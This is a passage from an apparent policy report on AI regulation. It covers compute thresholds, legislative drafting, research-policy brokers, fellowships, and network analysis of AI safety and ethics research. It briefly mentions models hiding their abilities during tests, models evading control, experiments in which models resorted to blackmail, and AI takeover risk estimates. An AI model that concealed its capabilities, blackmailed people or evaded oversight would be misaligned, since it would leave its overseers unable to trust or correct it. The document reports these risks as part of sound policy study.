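A lawyer needs the engineer to explain what the estimate leaves out. It covers the main training run, but companies then use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. California's law counts this later training, and another 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations of it would bring the total to 10²⁶. The engineer must also count only the parameters active for each token, because many models use only some of their parameters at a time. If this one used a tenth, the estimate would be 4.8 × 10²⁴, below every threshold in the table except the one for biology.

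### How the threshold lost its grip

The EU chose its compute threshold to single out the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models and tests on a single scale to measure progress over time, and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

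At that rate, work that needs 10²⁶ operations this year will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and will fall below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. A year later, the company in the example could match its own model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the extra duties in the EU too, unless the Commission intervened. The sixfold figure is an average, so progress on a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, could be faster or slower.

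Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53.

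In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the computation totals include reinforcement learning, and worried that international agreements based on monitoring computation would no longer work. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models could still be above the legal threshold. If so, the American laws still cover those models, but may not cover a nearly as capable model trained with less computation.

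Other researchers have the opposite worry, that a fixed threshold will catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Both worries can be justified at once. As computing gets cheaper, more companies train models above the threshold that are no longer remarkable, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models but also miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would have the reverse effect.

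### A cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using these thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and that the results should help decide which precautions are needed. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Computation suits this purpose because a company can estimate it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the EU AI Act, providers are expected to know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold.

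The EU's threshold already works partly like this. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, if it has evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data.

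This defence is convincing when the filter catches a harmless model, because its developer just has to do some paperwork. It is much weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, which may then never undergo the tests that would have revealed the danger. A first filter should therefore set a low threshold and impose light initial duties.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check that belief, because Anthropic's competitors keep their figures secret. The spending test exempts small firms, which would include one that found a cheap way to build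 something dangerous.

A law can instead define a frontier model by what it can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act does this, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This approach avoids the problem of efficiency, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and a model may hide its abilities. Tests are also imprecise. Anka Reuel of Stanford told the FAR.AI conference that if an AI agent that screens benefit claims has a reported accuracy of 90 per cent, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72 to 100 per cent.

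AI companies are also discussing pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company commit to limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at science or coding without changing its pretraining loss. A legislator who replaced computation with loss could end up with the same problem.

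The best approach would probably combine a low computing threshold, above which companies need only submit a short notification, with an agency that can designate any model that tests well enough to cause concern. The agency would need technical staff and a way to verify the companies' figures.

### What the other side hears

A researcher can know all these procedures and still misunderstand the people who use them. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts in AI regulation and design about explainability and contestability (the ability to challenge an AI decision). The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or challenge a decision, and discussed an algorithm that French authorities use to detect welfare fraud.

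Most participants grouped the cards on explanation in a similar way, but their groups for contestability ranged from "appeals procedure" to "control" and "auditing". Some knew the legal remedies well but had never come across the word "contestability", and one of them said "redress" instead. Another remarked that legal scholars focus on courts, though most of what the law does happens elsewhere. Designers also think of complaints systems and mediators.

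The word "explanation" was also ambiguous. Suppose the French system flags a woman for fraud, and an engineer tells her that a change of address and an irregular income raised her score. That describes how the system works, but she also needs to know why the agency is justified in treating those facts as suspicious and whom she can ask to reconsider. An engineer who promises a legislator "an explanation" may be offering only a description of how the system works.

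The meaning can also change after a law passes. Officials and companies turn its text into technical standards, national rules and then software, and each group interprets the previous one's work. One expert who had advised the EU admitted that their advisory group made explainability a principle knowing that it wasn't fully achievable, partly because people need it to challenge decisions. A later reader might mistake the principle for a technical specification. The study is small and relied partly on the researchers' own contacts, so it doesn't show how common these misunderstandings are, but an adviser still has good reason to ask a lawyer for an example before agreeing on a word.

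American state policymakers also have different concerns from researchers. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by 18 state AI committees with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 65 documents on AI risks.

| Risk | Documents in the catalogue that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
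| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The comparison favours the researchers, because the catalogue uses documents written to classify risks, while many committees were asking how their state could benefit from AI. The reports' vagueness is harder to excuse. They used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without explaining how to apply them, and one simply recommended legal protections against misuse. Committees also heard a lot from industry. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies and only three from civic groups.

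A legislator who has read such a report may never have come across the risk that worries a safety researcher most. Even so, committees in California and Illinois wrote two of the 18 reports, and both states have since passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An adviser could start with the transparency that legislators already want, then explain how it would help them discover a model that was evading control.

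### Late standards and a punctual code

In the EU, much of the technical detail is written after the law is passed. Companies that sell high-risk systems are waiting for formal standards that set out how to comply. A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been working on them since 2021. It missed its April 2025 deadline and a revised one that August, and by March 2026 there were proposals to delay the obligations until late 2027.

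The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was much faster. Work began in September 2024 under expert chairs, and officials confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate, a day before the obligations for those models took effect. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab, who described both processes at the FAR.AI conference, said that standards involve trade-offs between consensus, strength of enforcement, detail and speed. Formal standards tend to be slow. Participants all say they want standards, but many have reasons to prefer the laxest version or the slowest process.

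The code was easier to write than the standards because it is voluntary and concerns a small number of developers, while the standards must suit everything from hiring software to medical devices. But a researcher with a useful test had less than a year to get it into the code, and would have needed to know that drafting had begun. Researchers have more time with a standards committee, but a single sentence may take years of meetings.

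### A sentence for a lawyer to take apart

Suppose an engineer sends a state legislator this proposal: "Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPS must ensure that their models are safe." A legislative lawyer would object to most of its wording.

"FLOPS" can mean a total number of floating-point operations or the number per second, so a court might not know whether the law limits an amount or a speed. Changing it to "floating-point operations" would leave another gap, because a company that trained its model with integer arithmetic could argue that it had used none. The California law avoids this by counting integer operations as well. Lawyers find such gaps by imagining a client who wants to escape the law, much as a security specialist imagines an attacker.

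The same client would ask who counts as a developer. A hospital that slightly adjusts a finished model might become one by accident, while an AI company might avoid becoming one by moving its training to a subsidiary with no revenue. New York anticipated this kind of avoidance by counting the revenue of affiliates.

"Safe" is worse because policy documents use it to cover different harms. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts a 2022 White House document, which includes discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, with California's vetoed SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Adding "ensure" requires a guarantee of this undefined property, which no engineer could honestly give.

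The proposal also leaves out who enforces the duty, by what date, and what happens to a company that ignores it. Experts at AI companies make similar omissions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's line-by-line critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of an OpenAI proposal found that it explained how federal law should override state law far more fully than how anyone would define or measure the thresholds.

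Federal law also matters because Congress could override state AI rules. President Trump has urged it to do so, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would override some of them. An engineer could lose a year's work on a state definition, so the lawyer might suggest sending the same wording to Congress.

The lawyer's version might begin: "A person who trains a model using more than 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations in total, including any later training, must send the office the results of the tests it specifies at least 30 days before release." Further clauses would cover affiliates, set a fine and let the office change the threshold. Companies often use one model to write training data for another, and this wording doesn't settle whether the first model's computation counts towards the total. A lawyer could easily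 miss that gap, so the engineer should read the draft again.

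## Placing brokers between research and policy

The engineer and the lawyer could fix their clause because they were in touch. Most machine learning researchers don't know a legislative lawyer, and few legislators' offices have an engineer they can call about a draft. A broker is a person or organization through which two otherwise separate communities exchange knowledge. Unlike an ambassador, a broker may belong to neither community.

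### More than passing on findings

Suppose a state legislative committee has two days to decide whether a bill should require AI companies to monitor their models by reading the models' written reasoning. A search finds forty papers. A broker who knows the research picks three, leaving out the most cited one because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. The broker also knows which of two professors will admit the method's limits, and calls that professor.

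The committee's aide then objects that the state has nobody who could read the companies' records, so a company could file anything. This objection isn't in any of the papers. The broker takes it back to the researchers, who suggest planting violations in a test and reporting how many the monitor catches, a number one official could check. If the broker had only sent a summary of the papers, the researchers would never have heard about the staffing problem.

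R4D's *Scoping Study* of people who bring evidence to policymakers similarly describes them as identifying, filtering, interpreting and adapting evidence. They may be academics, ministry staff or even ministers. The study found that credibility was crucial to getting access. Technical skill was necessary but not sufficient, because reputation and political sense also mattered. A skilled engineer whom legislators don't trust would therefore make a poor broker, as would a popular lobbyist who can't recognize a bad experiment.

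Journalists can also act as brokers. Knight Foundation's *Bridging the Divide* describes how researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory helped a Wall Street Journal reporter investigate Meta. After the story came out, Meta said it was setting up a task force, leaders in Congress promised to investigate, and New Mexico drew on the reporting when it sued the company. The foundation had funded the observatory and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often research has such effects.

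### One person between two groups

People in a network act as brokers to the extent that others can reach each other only through them. In a hypothetical network, four AI researchers all know one another, and so do four legislative aides, but no researcher knows an aide. Priya, who used to train models and now works for a committee, knows all eight. She is the only connection between the researcher and the aide in each of the 16 possible pairs.

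If Priya takes a job in another city and loses touch, all 16 connections disappear. The others may not notice for months, because each has lost only one acquaintance and still has three colleagues to talk to. If Priya had first introduced one researcher to one aide, everyone could still reach everyone else in at most three steps. A second introduction, between a different researcher and a different aide, would keep the groups connected even if one of the first pair also left.

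Brokers who enjoy being indispensable have a reason not to make those introductions. Outsiders can also mistake a single contact for a solid connection. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 LessWrong post, the head of the French think tank CeSIA recalls being told several times that an institution was "already covered". Sometimes this meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

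### Fellows in government

Fellowships put people like Priya into government for a fixed term. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long run one for scientists in all fields, while Horizon and TechCongress specialise in technology. Horizon places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years, and has over 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

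Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry on a machine-compiled reference site, lists $2.9 million in seed money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from the foundation Good Ventures in 2023. It also reports a stipend of $113,000 and a cohort of 27. If those figures are right, stipends alone cost about $3 million a year per cohort.

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015. The 15 who began in January 2026 advise on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. A term lasts one year, according to Wikiwand's *TechCongress*. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 people placed by then had become full-time congressional staff.

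These figures count who took part and where they worked next, but they don't show whether any law was better as a result. The closest thing to evidence of an effect is anecdotes, such as TechCongress crediting a fellow in Nancy Pelosi's office with helping to obtain $7 billion for internet access during the pandemic. But many people work on a bill of that size, and it might have contained the same money without the fellow.

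If more offices wanted fellows than a programme could supply, the programme could test its effect by assigning fellows to offices at random. Engineers who did not know which offices had a fellow could then check the bills each office drafted for technical mistakes. With 15 fellows a year this would take several years, but it would be more informative than a list of former fellows' jobs.

A short term is another weakness. Collins spent a decade among physicists before he could pass as one, while a TechCongress fellow has a year to learn how Congress works and may leave just as people start asking for their advice. Fellows who stay on as staff avoid this problem, but they may lose touch with research, as Collins did when he stopped going to meetings.

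Some fellowships let people advise from outside government. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduces six people who worked part-time on AI safety policy for six months with the Federation of American Scientists. They wrote memos on subjects such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Stephenson and colleagues say that many officials want to act but lack time, technical capacity and staff. A fellow who works in an official's office helps with all three, whereas someone in the office has to find time to read a memo.

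### Standing organisations and "Troubling translation"

A standing organisation can keep relationships going when individuals leave. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders. The network matches officials with experts and helps them respond to new policies. Officials tend to stick to talking points when they represent their institutions, so Data & Society also holds private events where they can admit what puzzles them. A researcher can learn there, for example, that a procurement rule nobody had mentioned in public would make a proposal fail.

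The number of members again measures participation. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says in a testimonial that the network made a "night and day" difference to the expertise available to her. That is useful testimony about access, though Meyer also sits on the network's steering committee.

Meyer co-wrote a November 2025 article, *Troubling translation*, that defends this way of working. In it, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) object to the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers, because it overlooks how complicated policymaking is. They use two case studies to argue that meaningful relationships are key to informing AI governance with sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it.

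The argument is plausible because a relationship lets the aide in the earlier example tell the researchers about the missing staff, which a clearer summary of the papers would not. Research on persuasion also gives some reason to doubt the value of a single meeting. The CeSIA post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials may respond differently from voters, but they are at least as busy.

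Two case studies can show how relationships help, but they can't establish how often relationships are necessary. The authors also have a stake in the conclusion. Three of the four are affiliated with Data & Society, and one of them used to lead the collaborative, according to Internet Policy Review's *Charley Johnson*. The disagreement with advocates of translation may be smaller than it looks. R4D calls the people it studied "translators", meaning people who actively select and adapt evidence, and it found that they also depend on trust.

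### Collective assessments

Governments can also ask a large group of researchers to assess the evidence together. Those at the UK's 2023 summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its first full edition came out in early 2025 for the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The work took many months, even with administrative staff.

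Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that the report's main purpose is to bring evidence together, including evidence on which experts already agree. The report's authors can use work that hasn't been peer reviewed if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods. This helps them keep up with a fast-moving field, but readers have to trust their judgement. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. This opinion is informed but not independent, since Bommasani is one of the report's authors.

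An assessment does part of a broker's job very well. It can review more papers than any fellow could read, and a minister can't easily dismiss it as one person's opinion. It is much less useful to an aide who needs advice within days.

| | Size | Duration | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 100 current and former fellows | Up to two years each | Placements and later jobs |
| TechCongress | Nearly 140 fellows since 2015 | One year each | Placements and later jobs |
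| Federation of American Scientists | Six fellows in 2025 | Six months, part-time | Memos |
| Public Technology Leadership Collaborative | Over 500 members | Continuing | Members |
| International AI Safety Report | 96 experts for the 2025 edition | Many months | Experts and countries taking part |

### Should NeurIPS seek consensus?

In October 2025, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, go further than the report by getting researchers to agree on what the evidence implies for AI policy. Existing bodies produce and summarise evidence, but in Bommasani's view none has a proper process for reaching such agreement. NeurIPS is well respected and had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, so a consensus reached there would carry weight.

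The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the model for brokering between research and policy. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who argue in working groups until they agree rather than vote. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and record dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

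Bommasani suggests starting with small trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets year-round, accept papers on consensus in a special track for one year, or hold a debate and survey researchers before and after the conference. One subject would be thresholds for regulation. Researchers disagree about whether to base these on training computation, but they might agree on how accurately companies can measure it and how well it predicts risk. Legislators would still have to set the thresholds.

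Some researchers would object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, or that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts policy papers, that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on the need for better measurements.

A harder problem, which Bommasani takes from critics of the IPCC, is that seeking consensus tends to favour expected outcomes over extreme ones, and AI researchers disagree most about extreme risks. If NeurIPS published only what most of its members accepted, officials might conclude that the rest was unimportant. An accurate account of the disagreement, with the reasons on each side, would serve AI safety better than a weak consensus.

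The trials also leave out half of what makes the IPCC a broker. Governments help decide what the IPCC assesses and then review its summary, whereas the proposed working group would consist of leading machine learning researchers and people who study AI policy. Adding a few legislative aides would be easy and would show early whether the group was telling them anything they needed to know. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC. By Bommasani's own reasoning, parallel efforts could make agreement harder.

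### Is political will the real shortage?

More evidence would make little difference if officials already had enough but didn't want to act. The CeSIA post argues that the main constraint is now political will, because governments and companies aren't applying measures that experts already recommend. US law, for example, still doesn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In SaferAI's ratings, the highest-scoring AI company got 35 per cent for managing risk, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would have got 59 per cent. The post therefore recommends moving people from research into advocacy, and says US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

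That ratio comes from a 2025 count by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Its author used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to classify people, mostly by job title, and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The count covered AI governance but left out technical alignment researchers, so it doesn't describe US AI safety as a whole. Anyone called a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, even if they spent much of the week briefing officials. The author kept the list of names private but offered to show it to people with a specific objection.

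The ratio is sensitive to these choices. The count excluded the author's ten colleagues because their organisation was running out of money. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to 3.1. If the researchers spent a fifth of their time persuading officials, and did it as well as full-time advocates, the ratio would be about 1.7. The count also excluded government employees, such as former TechCongress fellows who now work for Congress, so it missed many brokers.

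Researchers probably outnumber advocates, but an exact count wouldn't show how many of each there should be. The post suggests equal numbers, or perhaps three advocates per researcher, without offering evidence that either ratio would work best.

None of the replies tested the ratio, but readers challenged other figures. According to the post, only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader who searched the submissions with an AI model found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. The author agreed that the original search had been too narrow, but maintained that under 1 per cent explicitly discussed risks to humanity's existence. The post had also used an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a smaller benefit. His estimate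 of the risk of an AI takeover under a strong international agreement had risen from about 7 to 19 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if things continued much as they were.

The SaferAI ratings also fit both diagnoses. The best company could raise its score from 35 to 59 per cent by copying its rivals, so that gap does look like a matter of will. Some of the remaining 41 points may be for well-understood precautions that no company takes, while others may need new research. *Position* (2024), which argues that AI governance needs more technical research and talent, warns that badly designed rules could burden researchers and favour large companies without making products safer.

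Much of what the post calls a lack of will is also a lack of knowledge among officials. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Similarly, the reports from American states that Migineishvili and colleagues studied discuss risks briefly and one at a time, while researchers stress that risks arise from a technology and its social setting together. A broker might be able to fill these gaps in knowledge, but more papers would not.

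Advocates need research too. The post's author shows policymakers experiments in which models resorted to blackmail, because they demonstrate the danger better than earlier work. A professional advocate replied with the results of a trial in which about 3,500 people read about eleven possible harms from AI. Job loss is the harm people most often mention unprompted, but it was one of the least effective at making participants want to act.

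Political will can disappear even as the evidence gets stronger. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls that the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become an "AI Action Summit" by 2025, where the US vice president said he wasn't there to talk about safety. Whittlestone recommends making the case for safety while preparing proposals for when interest returns. In the meantime, some proposals can serve goals that officials already have. A government that cares little about rogue AI may still want to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid. Brokers are well placed to find such proposals because they know what officials are worried about.

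### Loyalty, money and dependence

A fellow in a senator's office works for the senator, but former colleagues may expect help with a bill they favour. The broker may also start to hold back researchers' concerns to protect the relationship with officials. The CeSIA post describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The organisations feared that officials who disagreed with a named risk would stop reading, so the submission named none. That might be sensible at a first meeting, but if it continues, the broker stays on good terms with officials without ever telling them what the researchers fear.

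Official consultations can also put experts in an awkward position. *AI policymaking as drama* (Powell and McKelvey, 2024) describes researchers' roles in British and Canadian consultations on AI as often ambivalent. A broker who takes part should ask what officials can still change, because the researchers' involvement may only lend credibility to a decision already made.

Funding creates a less visible conflict of interest. Horizon's fellows come to their hosts fully funded, according to Rutgers, so an office gets a specialist for free and has little reason to ask who is paying. Longterm Wiki lists two backers, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which are closely linked. Open Philanthropy has also funded a good deal of AI safety work. An office drafting a law on AI should know about these links, though they don't show that the backers influence fellows' advice. NeurIPS has a similar problem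 with companies. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money and has industry representatives in its leadership, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Such rules would have to cover the conference's own income as well as its members' jobs.

Dependence on a few funders can also end a relationship suddenly. The Center for AI Policy closed after funders turned it down. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* attributes this to hiring mistakes as well as funders' preference for research over advocacy. The person who shared the news regretted losing relationships that had been hard to build. Joint publications can similarly depend on a few people, as the next section shows.

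A host can reduce the damage by having each fellow overlap with the next for a month. During that month, the outgoing fellow should introduce at least two researchers to two members of the office's staff, and leave a note listing which experts gave good advice and which objections the researchers haven't answered. A few weeks later, the office could call one of those researchers without going through either fellow, to check that the connection works.

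## Measuring how far the fields have integrated

Researchers measure the connections between fields mostly by counting publications, which are public and fairly easy to collect.

### What publications can show

Co-authorship shows who has worked together closely enough to publish a paper. Citations show whose work people use, or at least mention, and the mix of fields in a reference list shows where authors looked for ideas. These measures can give different results. A lawyer and an engineer may write a paper together that cites only machine learning research, while an economist may draw on AI safety research for years without meeting anyone who does it.

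Homophily is the share of collaborations that link people of the same group. Suppose four safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes six pairs. Three ethics researchers have formed two pairs among themselves, and two pairs link the two groups. Eight of the ten pairs stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. If the seven had chosen partners without regard to field, homophily would have been about 43 per cent, because 9 of the 21 possible pairs lie within a group.

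The Rao-Stirling index measures the diversity of a paper's references. To calculate it, researchers take every pair of different fields, multiply the two fields' shares of the references by each other and by the distance between the fields, then add up the results and double the total. Some researchers leave out the doubling, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. Distances run from 0 to 1 and are usually estimated from citation patterns. In an invented example, machine learning is 0.2 from statistics, 0.9 from law and 0.8 from philosophy, and law is 0.5 from philosophy.

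| Ten references | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 machine learning, 5 statistics | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 machine learning, 5 law | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 8 machine learning, 1 law, 1 philosophy | 2 × (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) | 0.28 |

The last paper cites the most fields but scores lower than the one above it, because eight of its references are to machine learning. Shannon entropy, a simpler measure, ignores the distance between fields and would give the first two papers the same score. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses entropy to compare branches of AI. It also reports that 30 per cent of machine learning's citations come from statistical disciplines. Entropy would treat those disciplines as no closer to machine learning than law is.

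References can also help locate trading zones. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, linked papers on complex systems that cited the same works. One specialty, the analysis of data from DNA chips, accounted for 2.3 per cent of the papers on neural networks but 46.3 per cent of that field's links with biology. The work that did most to connect the specialties overall was *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of computing routines, which people can use without understanding each other's theories.

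### Roytburg and Miller's network

The most detailed measurements in AI concern the split between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), built their dataset in five steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four were on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy systems.
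2. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 6,442 papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.
4. They divided each paper's safety keywords by all its keywords. A score of 1 made it a safety paper, 0 made it an ethics paper, and anything in between made it mixed.
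5. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers.

This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then drew one network linking authors who had written a paper together and another linking papers with an author in common. They excluded anyone with only one paper from the author network, which removed nearly four-fifths of the authors.

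Homophily was 83.1 per cent among authors and 71.2 per cent among papers. Roytburg and Miller think the papers look better connected than the authors because a few authors write with people in both fields. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily among the remaining authors rose to 85.8 per cent, and when they removed 400, it rose to 90.7 per cent.

They also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent on 88 per cent. (In the abstract, they attribute over 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but in the results they count authors.) They conclude that the two fields are structurally divided and that exchange between them depends on a small number of brokers.

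### How deep is the schism?

Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 2,328 (51 per cent) were classed as mixed. That is hard to reconcile with a schism, but the threshold for being classed as mixed is very low. An author with nine papers on jailbreaks and one on gender bias meets it, and a stray keyword is also enough. In the preprint of their study, Roytburg and Miller (2025) list "AI transparency" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term, so a paper containing the longer phrase would probably match both.

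When they tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. They added the language model to remove irrelevant papers, but still used keywords to classify the rest as safety or ethics. The 51 per cent is therefore probably too high. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, so many of these authors seem to keep their safety and ethics work in separate papers.

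The overall homophily figure, 83.1 per cent, is higher than both safety researchers' own figure (73.5 per cent) and ethics researchers' (68.2 per cent). This can happen because the overall figure isn't an average of the two. A pair with one researcher from each group counts only once in the overall figure but lowers both groups' own figures. In the invented example, safety researchers take part in eight pairs, six of them with each other, so their own figure is 75 per cent. Ethics researchers take part in four pairs, two of them with each other, so theirs is 50 per cent. There are ten pairs in total, eight of them within a group, so the overall figure is 80 per cent.

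Roytburg and Miller's numbers fit this arithmetic if there are only two groups. For every crossing pair, their figures imply about 2.8 pairs within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 pairs, or 83 per cent, are within one field. Mixed authors therefore seem to have had no group of their own. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled these authors, but may have excluded them or assigned each one to the field with more of that person's keywords.

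The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose an eighth researcher, Mei, has written papers with all seven of the others.

| How the count treats Mei | Pairs within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Mei out | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Puts Mei in the safety group | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| Puts Mei in a separate mixed group | 8 of 17 | 47% |

If Roytburg and Miller left mixed authors out, the 83.1 per cent covers only the 2,236 people who stayed on one side and omits those most likely to cross. If they assigned mixed authors to a side, some of the people they call "exclusively focused" on one field are not. In either case, the preference for one's own side is probably real, because two groups of similar size would have a homophily of only about 50 per cent by chance.

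The evidence that a few brokers hold the two sides together is weaker. Roytburg and Miller kept the network unchanged and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains, compared with 88.1 per cent in the real data. A few prolific people would connect almost any two groups in this network. The network's dependence on them is still a practical risk if they leave, but it has little to do with safety and ethics.

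They also report that the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent of authors fell to zero after they removed 100 authors. It fell to zero with random labels too. The top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so the removals presumably included all of them.

Safety and ethics researchers are closer in the co-authorship network than the word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when field labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

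### Where law and economics go

We can learn little from any of this about lawyers, economists or philosophers. The ethics keywords include "AI regulation", "copyright", "labor rights" and "economic displacement". A lawyer who studies liability and an economist who studies job losses would both count as ethics researchers, and a paper they wrote together would raise homophily even though it joined two professions. Many of their colleagues would not appear, because they publish in law reviews and economics journals.

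Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are not peer-reviewed and because the same work may appear twice. Those are sensible reasons, but much AI safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts. Policy staff may publish nothing, which is one reason the next section also covers job postings.

Later counts have not filled the gap for law and economics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted conference papers by topic. The ethics papers included 313 on the philosophical foundations of AI ethics and 183 on governance and law, while the safety papers included 21 on policy and governance. Economics had no category. These figures don't show which professions took part, because a computer scientist could have written any of the papers. Companies' papers are unlikely to help, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that AI companies have consistently given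 policy and governance research low priority.

### Other boundaries, other results

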